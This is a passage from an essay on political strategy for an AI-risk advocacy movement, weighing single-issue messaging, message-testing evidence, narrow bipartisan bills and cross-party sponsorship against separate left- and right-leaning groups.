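The Zika experiment gives some support for keeping a movement to a single issue, since linking Zika to global warming lost people without gaining any. AI Impacts likewise argues that more people agree with a movement about the environment alone than with one about the environment, abortion and Israel.

But the evidence is against keeping discipline by talking only about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. A campaign can talk about chatbots and children without taking a position on housing or the Middle East, but, as Leicht warned, the new allies it attracts could take over.

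Narrow bills may do more than narrow speeches to win support from both parties. After Trump tried to overturn the 2020 election, Congress rewrote the law on counting electoral votes, a highly partisan subject. According to Curry and Lee, the senators who led the effort confined it to flaws in that law and left out wider changes to voting rights. A more elaborate bill in the House won only ten Republican votes. The final version, close to the senators' original, passed in December 2022 with little controversy. Congress can also reach agreement by expanding a bill. The first large pandemic relief law of 2020 grew from $1 trillion to $2.2 trillion as Congress added Democrats' priorities to Republicans'.

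Laws that pass often have sponsors from both parties. In Curry and Lee's data, 83% of the successful priorities had the endorsement of at least one top minority leader. This overstates what a sponsor can do, because leaders prefer to endorse bills that will pass anyway. The experiments on oil drilling and immigration are better evidence, since participants followed the stronger argument when they thought the parties were close together. But a single sponsor may not create that impression. John McCain cosponsored a bill to cap emissions, and the parties still moved apart on climate change.

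Even so, recruiting both sides takes little effort and leaves more options if power changes hands. AI Impacts advises movements to keep trying after a split has begun, noting that in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubt about climate change. It also warns against relying too heavily on the history of one movement, but the advice would be sensible without that history.

Having separate groups for the left and the right is the option with the least evidence behind it. Leicht prefers small organisations that each speak for one constituency, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. A mistake by one group would do less damage to the others, and a conservative group would not have to defend a progressive one's slogans. No study seems to have compared this arrangement with a single mixed movement. Humans First split along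 these lines, and opponents still called it a left-wing front. Groups that share a funder would be safer disclosing it before a critic finds out.
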